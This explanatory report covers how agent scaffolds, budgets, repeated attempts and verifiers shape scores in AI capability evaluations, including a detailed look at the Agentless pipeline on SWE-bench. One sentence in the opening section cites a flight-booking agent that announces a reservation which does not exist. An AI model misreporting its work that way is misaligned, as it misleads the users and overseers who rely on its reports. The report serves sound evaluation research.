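# Task-specialised agent scaffolds and generic evaluation harnesses: which shows more of what a model can do

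## What is measured when a model is tested inside a scaffold

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, run a program or look at the result by itself, so using it to repair software or search a network for weaknesses requires other software that carries out such steps when the model's output calls for them. An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, together with the software that runs it. Engineers call this software the scaffold. It consists of the prompts, the tools, the loop that calls the model repeatedly, the handling of the context (the limited amount of text the model can take in at once) and the rule for stopping.

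AI developers, government institutes and non-profit evaluators mostly test models in a general-purpose scaffold and change it little between tasks or models. Outside builders are freer to specialise. A security company can design every prompt and tool around finding vulnerabilities, and a research group can do the same for fixing bugs. Some of these builders have reported much higher scores than evaluators obtained from the same model. A specialised scaffold may bring out ability that the general-purpose test missed, but it may also just use more compute on each task or happen to suit one model. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what goes into a test score.

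### One run, step by step

In one example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent must fix a flaw that lets people log in to an application with an empty password. Suppose an evaluator gives this task to the general-purpose agent described in *ReAct Agent*, a documentation page for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software.

The run starts with a copy of the application in an isolated computing environment and a short description of the fault. The scaffold adds its own instructions before the description. By default, they tell the model that it has several tools, should reason before acting, and should call a tool named "submit" once it has an answer. The evaluator has also chosen the tools, for example a command line and a text editor.

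The model replies with a few sentences of reasoning and a tool call, perhaps a search for the file that handles logins. The scaffold has to recognise the call in the model's output, execute it and pass back the result. Even at this step, small choices in the scaffold's design can affect whether a run succeeds. Some models write their tool calls as plain text, and Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that a strict parser treats a stray comma in such a call as a failure, while a permissive one recovers the call and continues.

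The model reads the search result, reasons again, opens the file and edits it. It can test the repair before submitting, but this loop does not require it to; a scaffold built for code repair could make the test compulsory. If the model stops calling tools without submitting, the scaffold sends it a stock request to proceed or submit. If the conversation outgrows the context, the run ends, unless the evaluator has switched on an option that trims the conversation by roughly 30 per cent and continues. Trimming may remove something the model still needs. Models also sometimes repeat the same steps without making progress, so UK AISI's *Agent Basics* advises evaluators always to set a limit on messages, time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

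After the model submits its work, two tests check that the repaired application rejects an empty password and a missing one. The model's claims about what it did don't affect the result. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome because the two can differ. For example, a flight-booking agent can announce a reservation that does not exist in the airline's database.

The loop in this example is ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting". It is the usual generic harness, meaning a scaffold that an evaluator applies with little change across many tasks and models. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *ReAct*. An agent ordinarily chooses each action from a set A of things it can do to its environment. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An element of L is a thought, which doesn't change the environment but is added to the context and so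 influences the next choice.

The gains in that first paper depended on the task. With Google's PaLM-540B model, ReAct answered 27.4 per cent of HotpotQA's multi-step questions correctly, against 25.7 per cent for actions without thoughts and 29.4 per cent for thoughts without actions. On Fever, a fact-checking set, ReAct beat both. The best prompting results on both sets came from combining ReAct with a majority vote over separately sampled chains of reasoning, as many as 21 per question. These hybrids used both a better method and more computation, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed, and later work has had the same problem.

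Zhu and colleagues describe ReAct as the paradigm on which agent systems have largely converged. UK AISI recommends it as the baseline for judging more complex agents, and remarks that it is surprisingly hard to hand-tune an agent that beats it on a diverse set of tasks. That remark is based on practitioners' experience rather than a measured result, and it depends largely on the tasks being diverse, since a builder who cares about one class of task does not need to beat ReAct on the others.

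The word "harness" is used in different ways. Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that hands out tasks, records runs, grades them and adds up the results, and "agent harness" for the scaffold in which the model acts. UK AISI divides an Inspect evaluation into datasets, solvers and scorers, and the scaffold is part of the solver. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tools the model works from and "harness" for what makes the agent run. For simplicity, "test runner" here means the grading infrastructure, and "scaffold" means everything around the model during a run.

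The scaffold isn't always separate from the scorer. Inspect's ReAct agent, for example, can be set to allow multiple attempts, in which case it checks the model's answer with the task's own scorer and lets the model try again if the answer is wrong. Someone looking for unknown bugs has no such scorer.

### The score and what it bounds

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write an agent as a pair, model and harness, and divide the harness into six jobs: what the model observes, what enters its context, the control loop, the available actions, stored state, and verification. A plain ReAct loop leaves most of the last job to the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accordingly write a benchmark score as B(M, H), a function of model and harness together. For the present purpose it helps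 to make two more inputs explicit:

S(model, scaffold, tasks, budget)

The budget is what the evaluator allows per task in tokens, money, time and number of attempts. It belongs in the formula because scaffolds use very different amounts of these resources. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between harnesses, while pass rates for the same model stayed within 8 percentage points. The number of attempts matters just as much. If an agent solves a task in 75 per cent of independent runs, an evaluator who allows three attempts could report a success rate of about 98 per cent by requiring at least one success, or about 42 per cent by requiring all three to succeed.

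The specialisation gain is then the score in a task-specialised scaffold (one whose tools, prompts or steps someone designed for one class of task) minus the score in a generic harness, with everything else equal:

G = S(model, specialised, tasks, budget) − S(model, generic, tasks, budget)

A hypothetical example shows why scaffolds should be compared at equal budgets. A model solves 40 of 100 tasks in an evaluator's generic harness at $1 per task, and 60 in an outside team's specialised pipeline at $5 per task. The pipeline's advantage appears to be 20 points. But if the model would solve 52 tasks in the generic harness at $5 per task, the specialisation gain at that budget is only 8 points, and the other 12 come from the extra spending.

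A second quantity is the elicitation gap, the difference between a model's measured score and the score it could reach with better elicitation. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the capability it has, whether by prompting, tools, scaffolding or further training. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents government bodies from ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators who neglect elicitation risk "significantly misestimating what a model can do". Evaluators don't observe the score with better elicitation directly, because nobody has tried every prompt, tool and training method.

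A specialised scaffold is one way to elicit a model's abilities, so at a given budget the elicitation gap of a generic test is at least as large as any demonstrated specialisation gain. If a specialised scaffold scores no higher, the size of the gap remains unknown, because the generic harness may have already brought out everything the model can do, or the specialised scaffold may have been poor.

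A single score is best read as a lower bound, because a success shows that the model can do the task, at least under those conditions, while a failure may come from the model or from another part of the test setup. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, tried to sort failures into three kinds in its elicitation guidelines. "Spurious" failures, such as those caused by a bug that cuts off the task instructions, have an easy fix that works across tasks. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" fall between the two. Either an easy fix for one kind of task may do harm on others, or building an equivalent fix for every task isn't feasible. One of METR's examples is a browsing tool that needs special handling for certain websites.

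The designer of a specialised scaffold can make many trade-offs that the designer of a generic harness avoids because the harness has to work for every task. These trade-offs are therefore a reasonable place to look for a gain from specialisation. METR called its failure categories reasoned guesses and had not tested whether failures fall into them.

A score may not be a valid lower bound on what a model can do if the model memorised the answer, the grader was faulty or the agent got lucky. An evaluator who tries many scaffolds and reports the best one has partly selected for luck, and a scaffold tuned to one set of tasks may do worse on new ones. METR therefore separates the tasks evaluators use to improve the agent from those they use for the final test, and treats a much higher score on the first set as a warning sign. Published scores for specialised agents need the same scrutiny.

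### Generic, specialised and product scaffolds

Some scaffolds are generic, such as the plain ReAct loop. Others are specialised, such as Agentless, a code-repair pipeline in which the programmer, rather than the model, sets the order of the steps. Much of the everyday work with agents uses a third kind, the product harness. This is a general-purpose agent product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which its vendor often tunes to its own models.

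A product harness is built for general use but specialised to a model. If a Claude model scores higher in Claude Code than in a ReAct loop, the cause could be better engineering that would help any model, or a fit between this product and this model. Neither is specialisation to a task. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether task specialisation appears to help. A specialised pipeline might beat a ReAct loop but lose to Codex with the same model, and its builder could truthfully report a gain from specialisation even though a user would have done better with the general product.

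The benefit of tuning varies. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own general scaffolds, using two models that were current in late 2025. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7 per cent of resamples of the data. With GPT-5, Codex gave a longer time horizon than Triframe, a scaffold in which parallel calls to the model propose and rate each action, in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was significant, and a fourfold increase in Claude Code's token budget barely changed the result.

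Yet Zhang and colleagues cite a public leaderboard on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, where the same Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent in a standardised scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. A leaderboard comparison is weaker evidence than a matched experiment, but this result and METR's could both be correct. METR's tasks run without human involvement, whereas people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although no user was present to reply. METR also tested plain GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might suit Codex better. A model can also work better in one scaffold than another without tuning by a vendor. In METR's preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, though METR had optimised neither scaffold for either model family.

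### Three readings of a score

People base decisions on these scores. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes a common procedure for dangerous capabilities: identify abilities that would appear before the dangerous one, design stand-in tasks for them, try to get the model to do those tasks, and halt development or deployment if it succeeds. The procedure assumes that the early ability appears far enough ahead of the dangerous one, in time and computing power, for evaluators to notice it. Weak elicitation reduces that margin because it can delay detection of the early ability.

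Some evaluations have made too little effort to draw out what a model can do. Anthropic acknowledged, according to a statement quoted in the forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason in writing first, though it believed the resulting gap was small. If a developer or a public body judges a model safe because of a score that an outside builder later exceeds, the judgement may still be right, but that score no longer supports it. In 2025 XBOW, a security company, claimed to have exceeded earlier test results for GPT-5 in this way.

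Much of the disagreement over scaffolds arises because people interpret the same score differently. Some treat it as a property of the model. For that purpose, testers should run every model in the same scaffold, which Zhu and colleagues compare to testing wing sections in one wind tunnel. Scaffold differences then don't affect the ranking, but the ranking holds only for that scaffold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, reports that changing only the scaffold moves scores on SWE-bench Verified, another set of coding tasks, by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and 15 per cent for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

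Others want to evaluate the whole system, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold at a particular price. Buyers need this information, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers purchasing decisions among other uses. Zhang and colleagues argue that only this interpretation of a score is well defined, given how results are currently reported. A specialised scaffold is appropriate here because it is part of the system being sold.

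The remaining interpretation is what a determined user could achieve with the model, and most of the safety argument depends on it. No single run measures this. Epoch AI suggests using a standard scaffold to compare models and leading products such as Claude Code to assess the frontier of capability. This is sensible, but a determined user may build something that no vendor sells. Evaluators can only combine the best score so far with a judgement about how much it could still improve. METR makes this judgement explicit. Under its protocol for testing autonomous capabilities (METR, 2024), evaluators consider whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance, and can adjust the score upwards to allow for later elicitation. The accompanying guidelines have evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and recommend that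 a second team later try to prove them wrong.

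## Why a specialist build could raise or lower a score

To judge whether another team could improve on a measured score, evaluators need some idea of how scaffolds raise scores. Guo and colleagues count logging, isolation, permissions and cost accounting among the parts of a scaffold that developers can reuse for almost any task. Other parts shape what the model observes, what actions it can take, what it remembers, how it checks its work and how it recovers from errors. Guo and colleagues expect these to depend more on the task, so a specialist's advantage should come mainly from them.

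### What a specialist can add

The simplest addition is domain knowledge written into the prompt, and the useful knowledge is often more about procedure than facts. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, compared a general agent built on Codex with an agent designed for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The specialised agent had no extra information about rules or solutions, but it organised the work by level and attempt and managed restarts. The general agent's description of the game already included the convention for restarting. When Rodionov moved the restart decision from the model to a script, the general agent closed roughly 34 to 60 per cent of the gap with the specialised one. A model can evidently have information without acting on it reliably, and a little code can make up for that. However, Rodionov's experiments do not separate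 better procedure from additional computation, so some of the gain may come from the agent working longer.

More guidance can also lower scores. In AGI Maze, a set of labyrinths, Rodionov let agents play seven tutorials before the scored labyrinth. The tutorials lowered the scores of agents running GPT-5.5. With the newer GPT-5.6-sol, they raised scores at one reasoning setting and had small, mixed effects at a higher one.

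Tools may also raise a score. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added components one at a time to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that works through the command line. They tested each addition on ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program from scratch and can run a reference program to see how its own should behave. Four tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files raised the score by 4.6 percentage points with Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But such tools would be useful for almost any coding task, so an evaluator could add them to a generic harness.

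Hu and colleagues came closer to testing specialisation when they let their scaffold delegate work to subagents, which are separate runs of the model with a fresh context. Subagents with general software-engineering roles, such as architecture design and test generation, lowered both models' scores. Subagents for analysing the reference program's behaviour, comparing the new program with it and reviewing the submission raised the scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points, more than any other single component. With both models, runs with these task-specific subagents used fewer prompt tokens than runs with general ones, so reading more text doesn't explain the difference. They tried these roles only on ProgramBench, and part of the gain may be specific to it.

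A specialist may also make better use of the context. When Hu and colleagues added a component that compressed long histories, prompt tokens fell by 54 per cent with Qwen and 77 per cent with DeepSeek, but scores also fell, by 4.9 and 3.9 points. They attribute the drop in scores to the compression removing requirements and debugging details that the model needed later. Someone who knows which details matter for a class of task can exempt them from trimming, which is harder to do in a general-purpose harness.

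Some builders go further and move part of the reasoning into ordinary code. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger AI models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. The small model averaged 48.8 per cent across four benchmarks when called directly and 76.3 per cent over 57 scaffolded runs. With the best scaffold, it beat plain GPT-5.4 on all four. The AI-built scaffolds still trailed human-inspired ones where the reasoning was hard to turn into fixed code. The baseline had no scaffold, so these figures do not show that a specialised scaffold beats a generic one. A score obtained this way also partly reflects the ability of whoever wrote the code, which matters much more for judging what the model itself can do than for judging what a determined user could do with it.

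### Repeated attempts and verifiers

The largest apparent gains can come from methods that need no specialisation, such as repeated sampling. Suppose a model solves a task in 10 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent and a perfect verifier picks out a correct answer whenever there is one, the chance of success with 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 87.8 per cent.

Perfect verifiers are rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, warns that even software tests can pass wrong answers and fail right ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this case. Let a be the probability that a single attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it, and let s be the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt at all, right or wrong. If the system makes N attempts and submits the first accepted answer, it succeeds with probability

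(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Suppose a verifier accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones, and 10 per cent of attempts are correct. The chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, a, is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The chance that an attempt is accepted at all, s, is 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. A run of twenty attempts then succeeds about 63 per cent of the time.

| Attempts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Success |
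|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 0% | 87.8% |
| 20 | 90% | 0% | 84.8% |
| 20 | 90% | 1% | 79.6% |
| 20 | 90% | 5% | 63.0% |
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 66.7% |

Rejecting a tenth of the right answers lowers success by only 3 points, because another right answer may come along later. Accepting one wrong answer in 20 lowers it far more. Wrong answers are nine times as common as right ones here, so a third of everything the verifier accepts is wrong, and success cannot rise above two-thirds. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, stress that this ceiling holds however many attempts are made. When they also penalised submitting wrong code, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

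The formula assumes that every task is equally hard, but real tasks vary in difficulty. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempts a set of 128 mathematics problems and has an average success rate of 27 per cent. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96 per cent of them. The real figure is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. A 10 per cent success rate could likewise mean a one-in-ten chance on every task, or certain success on a tenth of the tasks and no chance on the rest, in which case 20 attempts would solve no more tasks than one attempt.

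A verifier's error rates also depend on the model whose answers it checks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Iyengar found that the standard tests passed 1.5 per cent of wrong answers from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that, among solutions that pass such tests, a larger share is wrong when the model is weaker. These findings are compatible because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes are harder to catch. A builder who changes the model therefore has to measure the verifier's error rates again. A verifier can also lower the score when the agent has only one attempt. In Iyengar's analysis of agents on SWE-bench Verified, filtering one patch per task through a verifier reduced success from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and there was nothing to submit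 in their place.

A generic harness with the same 20 attempts and the same verifier also goes from 10 to 63 per cent, so this gain does not depend on a scaffold designed for the task. Now suppose a specialist's prompts and tools raise the success rate of a single attempt from 10 to 15 per cent. With 20 attempts and the imperfect verifier, the specialised scaffold reaches about 74.5 per cent. A builder who compares this with one attempt in the generic harness will report a gain of 64.5 points, but the gain is only 11.5 points when both have the same number of attempts and the same verifier.

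A verifier built for one class of task is harder to classify. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had their model write 40 candidate patches and 40 tests for each bug. They discarded any test that did not fail on the unrepaired code, ran the remaining tests on every patch and submitted the patch with the best results. Going from one patch and one test to 40 of each raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 48.0 to 60.4 per cent, still below what the same patches could score if they were selected using the benchmark's own tests. Requiring a test to fail before the repair makes sense only for fixing bugs, but an evaluator could apply the same rule to patches from a general agent.

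The cleanest solution is to add the specialist scaffold's features one at a time. An evaluator can run the generic harness with one attempt, then with as many attempts as the specialist uses and a general method for choosing among them, then with the specialist's verifier, and finally run the full specialist scaffold. The change in score at the last step measures the effect of the prompts, tools and division of work. Readers who regard a task-specific verifier as specialisation can also include the change from the previous step.

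### The cost of fixed steps

Many specialised scaffolds, like Agentless, are fixed workflows. A workflow for repairing code might find the faulty file, write a patch and then choose among candidates. Suppose these stages succeed 80, 50 and 90 per cent of the time when the earlier stages have succeeded. The whole workflow then succeeds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36 per cent of the time, less often than its weakest stage. If the first stage picks the wrong file, even good later stages will work on the wrong file unless the workflow can go back and choose again.

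A builder who measures each stage separately on all tasks, rather than only on those where the earlier stages went well, cannot simply multiply the results. Overall success could be as high as 50 per cent if every stage fails on the same hard tasks, or as low as 20 per cent if each stage fails on different ones.

Retry loops recover some of the loss. If a reliable check catches failures in the middle stage and allows one independent retry, that stage's success rate rises from 50 to 75 per cent and the workflow's from 36 to 54 per cent. Restarting the entire workflow once after a failure raises its success rate to 1 − 0.64², or 59 per cent, but uses up to twice the compute. Both figures assume a verifier that can recognise failures. The Kimi-Dev pipeline limits the effect of early errors by starting each of its 40 patches with a separate search for the faulty file, so a wrong location ruins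 only that patch.

An agent that chooses its own steps also accumulates errors. If it takes 100 steps, gets each one right 99 per cent of the time and can never repair a mistake, it succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, almost the same as the three-stage workflow. An agent can do better if it can notice mistakes and go back to fix them. Yang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. Fixed workflows are modular and stable, and developers can improve each stage separately, but they struggle when a repair needs several rounds of changes. Agents adapt more easily, but they have to explore, reason and use tools over tens or hundreds of steps while keeping track of the whole history. A fixed workflow should therefore help most when a task rarely requires backtracking, or when the model is poor at detecting its own mistakes.

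### How a specialised scaffold can hide capability

A fixed plan also restricts the model to strategies that the designer foresaw. For example, a repair pipeline might let the model edit only source files chosen in the first stage. If the fault is in a configuration file, the model cannot fix it, even if it would have found the problem within minutes by running the program from a command line. An evaluator who used only this pipeline would underestimate the model, because the low score would be due to the plan. The danger is probably greater for models stronger than those the designer had in mind, because they are more likely to have a workable alternative that the pipeline rules out.

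A scaffold may also clash with the way a model learned to use tools. Guo and colleagues note that a strong model can perform poorly if its scaffold offers the wrong set of actions or overloads the context. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed a public leaderboard of agents, speculate that a mismatch could arise when a vendor trains a model inside its own product harness, as Anthropic could do with Claude in Claude Code. The model may then fit that harness closely and work less well elsewhere, and an outside builder could even see a scaffold's score fall when a new version of the model comes out. Their data show that the same scaffold can help some models and hinder others, but don't establish the cause.

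Sometimes the clash is just a software fault. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three general scaffolds on questions that require browsing and reading files. A defect in the software connecting the scaffolds to the models made some runs fail, mostly runs of Anthropic models in the two more structured scaffolds. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 was 14 points when the failed runs were counted as wrong and 28 points when they were excluded, although excluding them may also have changed the mix of questions. A builder who gave up on a structured scaffold after testing it with this defect would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its design.

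### Two predictions about stronger models

If specialised scaffolds mainly make up for weaknesses in the model, their advantage should shrink as models improve. Rodionov describes the hypothesis that stronger models increasingly construct useful procedures for themselves, and relates it to Richard Sutton's argument for general methods that exploit growing computation. This report calls that process absorption. Guo and colleagues describe one way it could happen, in which developers train planning, tool use, checking and recovery into the model. For example, a model that always reproduces a bug before trying to fix it gains nothing from a pipeline that forces it to do so.

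The opposite prediction, amplification, is that stronger models make better use of complex scaffolds, so the gains persist or grow. Such scaffolds leave more decisions to the model, such as when to delegate, which guidance to load and what to do with a subagent's report. A weak model may make these decisions badly and do better with a simple loop. Gundlach and colleagues consider it possible that future models will design whatever tools they need, but think it more likely that scaffolds will remain important or become more so.

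Early results do not settle the matter. Hu and colleagues found that gains from scaffolding shrank on bug repair but grew on larger, more open-ended tasks. Starace predicted in advance that stronger models would be less sensitive to scaffolds, but the prediction failed. Both studies compared simpler scaffolds with more elaborate ones, so they offer only indirect evidence about specialisation. Absorption and amplification could also both be right. If evaluators keep moving to harder tasks as models improve, scaffold gains could shrink on every existing benchmark and still be large on the newest.

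To tell the predictions apart, researchers need to measure the specialisation gain for models of different strength on the same tasks. Absorption implies a smaller gain for stronger models, and amplification implies an equal or larger one. Measuring the gain in percentage points can mislead. If a scaffold doubles every model's odds of success, a model that solves 50 per cent of tasks rises to 67 per cent, a gain of 17 points, while one that solves 90 per cent rises to 95 per cent, a gain of 5. The stronger model appears to benefit less, though the effect on the odds is identical. Gundlach and colleagues therefore convert each success rate p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), on which doubling the odds always adds 0.69.

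Starace's analysis works on the same scale. It estimates the effects of the model, the scaffold and the difficulty of each question, then tests whether letting each scaffold's effect differ between models improves the fit. A specialisation effect that falls as models get stronger would support absorption, and one that rises would support amplification. The comparison needs several models from more than one developer, because a difference between model families can look like a difference in strength.

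The specialised scaffold should also be updated for each model. One built to compensate for older models' weaknesses will help a newer model less, even if a fresh design would help it just as much. A test of what outsiders could achieve would need to use tasks the builders had not seen, after they had spent equal time adapting their scaffold to each model. The generic harness would need the same budget, verifier and access to information. Starace's ReAct baseline, for instance, used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so comparisons with it mix the effects of the tool and the control loop.

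Hu and colleagues suggest that models may have had special training on bug-repair tasks because the industry has focused on them so heavily. That training would make models less dependent on the scaffold, but only on those tasks. If the specialist scaffold's advantage shrinks only on such familiar tasks, special training is the more likely explanation. A similar decline on new kinds of task would be much stronger evidence for absorption.

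## Fixed-workflow coding pipelines against general coding agents

Much of the public evidence on fixed workflows comes from bug repair, and most of that comes from one benchmark, SWE-bench. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) that the project's developers later resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.

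A patch counts only if it passes all the hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two kinds. Some tests fail on the original code and pass after the developers' fix, so they check that the patch solves the problem. Others pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch has not broken something else. In principle, the patch need not resemble the developers' fix.

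Researchers mostly use two smaller versions of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite has 300 problems, chosen to be self-contained and easier than average. SWE-bench Verified has 500, which OpenAI selected after 93 software developers screened 1,699 problems for vague descriptions and unfair tests. The screening removed 68.3 per cent of them. One problem in the original set reported that the scikit-learn library ignored a setting, but to pass, a patch had to produce a warning with the exact wording that the library's developers had settled on in a later discussion, which the agent could not see.

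*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the surviving set as mostly simple bug fixes in familiar repositories. The screeners estimated that only 45 of the 500 tasks would take an experienced developer more than an hour. Such tasks should suit a fixed workflow, because most call for the same steps in the same order: find the faulty code, change it and test the change.

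### Agentless on one issue

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, built a pipeline around those steps. They argued that the models of the time used complicated tools badly, made poor decisions when planning for themselves and seldom recovered from misleading feedback. Agentless therefore prompts the model with a series of narrow questions and leaves the rest to ordinary code, so the model never decides what to do next.

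Xia and colleagues show what a good test looks like using an issue from sqlfluff, a program that checks database queries for bad style. Sqlfluff is not among the 12 projects that supply the benchmark's test problems. Under its rule L060, people should write COALESCE instead of two older functions, IFNULL and NVL. The issue is a request for a warning that names the function the person used.

Agentless starts with localisation. It gives the model the issue and a tree of the project's folder and file names, without the files' contents, and prompts it to list suspicious files. For the sqlfluff issue, a good answer would include the file that defines rule L060. A separate search ranks pieces of code by their similarity to the issue text, and Agentless keeps the three files that rank highest across both methods. It then shows the model the names of the classes and functions in these files, without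 their code, and prompts it to pick the relevant ones. Finally, it shows the full code of those parts and prompts the model for the exact places to edit. It repeats this last step to get four sets of locations, since any one set may be wrong.

In the repair stage, Agentless gives the model the chosen code with ten lines of context on either side. The model writes each patch as a short passage to find and its replacement, which is cheaper and less error-prone than rewriting the file. Agentless collects ten patches for each set of locations, or 40 in all.

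In validation, Agentless has to choose one of the 40 patches without the hidden tests. The model writes 40 candidate tests meant to reproduce the reported fault. For sqlfluff, such a test runs the checker on a query containing both old functions and looks for two warnings, each naming the right function. Agentless discards any test that doesn't show the fault on the original code and keeps the most common of the rest. It also runs the project's existing tests, leaving out those that the model thinks a correct fix might legitimately change. It keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests, then narrows these to the ones that pass the new test. If none pass, it ignores the new test. Finally, it chooses the most common remaining patch, counting patches that differ only in spacing or comments as identical.

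With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 Lite tasks, or 32.0 per cent, at an average cost of $0.70. Xia and colleagues also measured how many tasks were still on course at each point:

| Point in the pipeline | Share of the 300 tasks |
|---|---|
| The right files are among those selected | 81.7% |
| The right classes and functions are still included | 58.3% |
| The right places to edit are in the four sets combined | 56.3% |
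| At least one of the 40 patches is correct | 42.0% |
| The submitted patch is correct | 32.0% |

A bug can sometimes be fixed somewhere other than where the developers fixed it, so the location figures are not strict upper limits. They still show how much a fixed order of steps can hurt performance. The largest loss, 23 points, comes when the model has to pick functions from an outline, and Agentless cannot go back and look again.

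The last step loses another 10 points. Agentless solved 77 tasks with voting alone, 81 when it also used the existing tests, and 96 when it added the new tests. It produced a new test that seemed to reproduce the fault for 213 tasks, but the developers' own fix passed only 94 of these tests. The new tests probably helped anyway because the pipeline can ignore a bad test that rejects every patch.

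### Whether the budgets matched

The main rival was SWE-agent, a scaffold in which the model chooses its own steps and uses commands designed for viewing, searching and editing code. Guo and colleagues credit it with first showing that a better interface can raise SWE-bench scores without changing the model. SWE-agent is a general coding agent, but it is not a generic harness in the strict sense because its tools are specialised for software. Comparing it with Agentless mainly tests whether the programmer or the model should set the order of the work.

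With GPT-4o, SWE-agent solved 55 of the Lite tasks, or 18.3 per cent, against 96 for Agentless. On Verified, SWE-agent scored 23.2 per cent and Agentless 38.8 per cent. Xia and colleagues took the SWE-agent results, like those of all their baselines, from the public leaderboard or the developers' own publications rather than running SWE-agent themselves.

Agentless and SWE-agent differed in both attempts and spending. Agentless generated 40 patches for each task and chose among them, while SWE-agent's score came without this selection step. But SWE-agent cost $2.53 per task and used about 498,000 tokens, more than six times as many as Agentless. Its long runs were expensive because the model has to process the growing history again at each step.

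Extra sampling explains only part of the difference. When Agentless wrote four patches per task instead of 40, it still solved 80 tasks, and its lead over SWE-agent fell from 41 tasks to 25. No one gave SWE-agent a similar set of tests and several attempts to choose from. Doing so might have narrowed the gap further, but it would have made SWE-agent even more expensive. For someone with GPT-4o and a fixed budget in 2024, Agentless was the better way to fix these bugs.

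The result changes when the baseline is AutoCodeRover-v2, an agent with its own tools for searching code. It solved 92 Lite tasks with GPT-4o, four fewer than Agentless, and 192 Verified tasks, two fewer than Agentless. These differences are too small to favour either design. Closed commercial systems scored up to 43 per cent on Lite, though many of their developers did not disclose which model they used.

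A later comparison by another group avoids some of these problems. Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025), in *TDFlow*, ran several scaffolds themselves on Lite, all with GPT-4.1. Agentless solved 61.0 per cent of the tasks at $0.53 each. Two general coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, solved 49.0 per cent at $0.89 and 47.8 per cent at $1.32. However, every system received the hidden tests, and Agentless could use them to choose among up to 40 patches, so it had a nearly perfect verifier. The agents could run the same tests as they worked but submitted the result of one run. Han and colleagues suspect that Agentless did well because of its many patches.

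Agentless roughly matched the leading closed systems on issues whose descriptions included some information about the fault's location, but the closed agents did better when there was no clue. Xia and colleagues attribute this gap to the agents' more elaborate search tools. It also fits the expectation that fixed steps work best when the model rarely needs to change course.

### OpenAI's use of Agentless

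OpenAI's results are a useful check because it had no stake in Agentless. Before releasing Verified in August 2024, it ran GPT-4o once in each of several open-source scaffolds that had done well on the original leaderboards, using default or documented settings. Agentless came first, with 33.2 per cent. Xia and colleagues later reported 38.8 per cent with the same version of GPT-4o. The difference of 28 tasks may reflect improvements to the pipeline, different settings or luck.

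OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of its tests of whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It got a higher estimate of its own model's abilities from a university group's pipeline than from the other open scaffolds it tried. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7 to 28.3 per cent depending on the scaffold, and concluded that risk assessments should take account of later improvements by outsiders.

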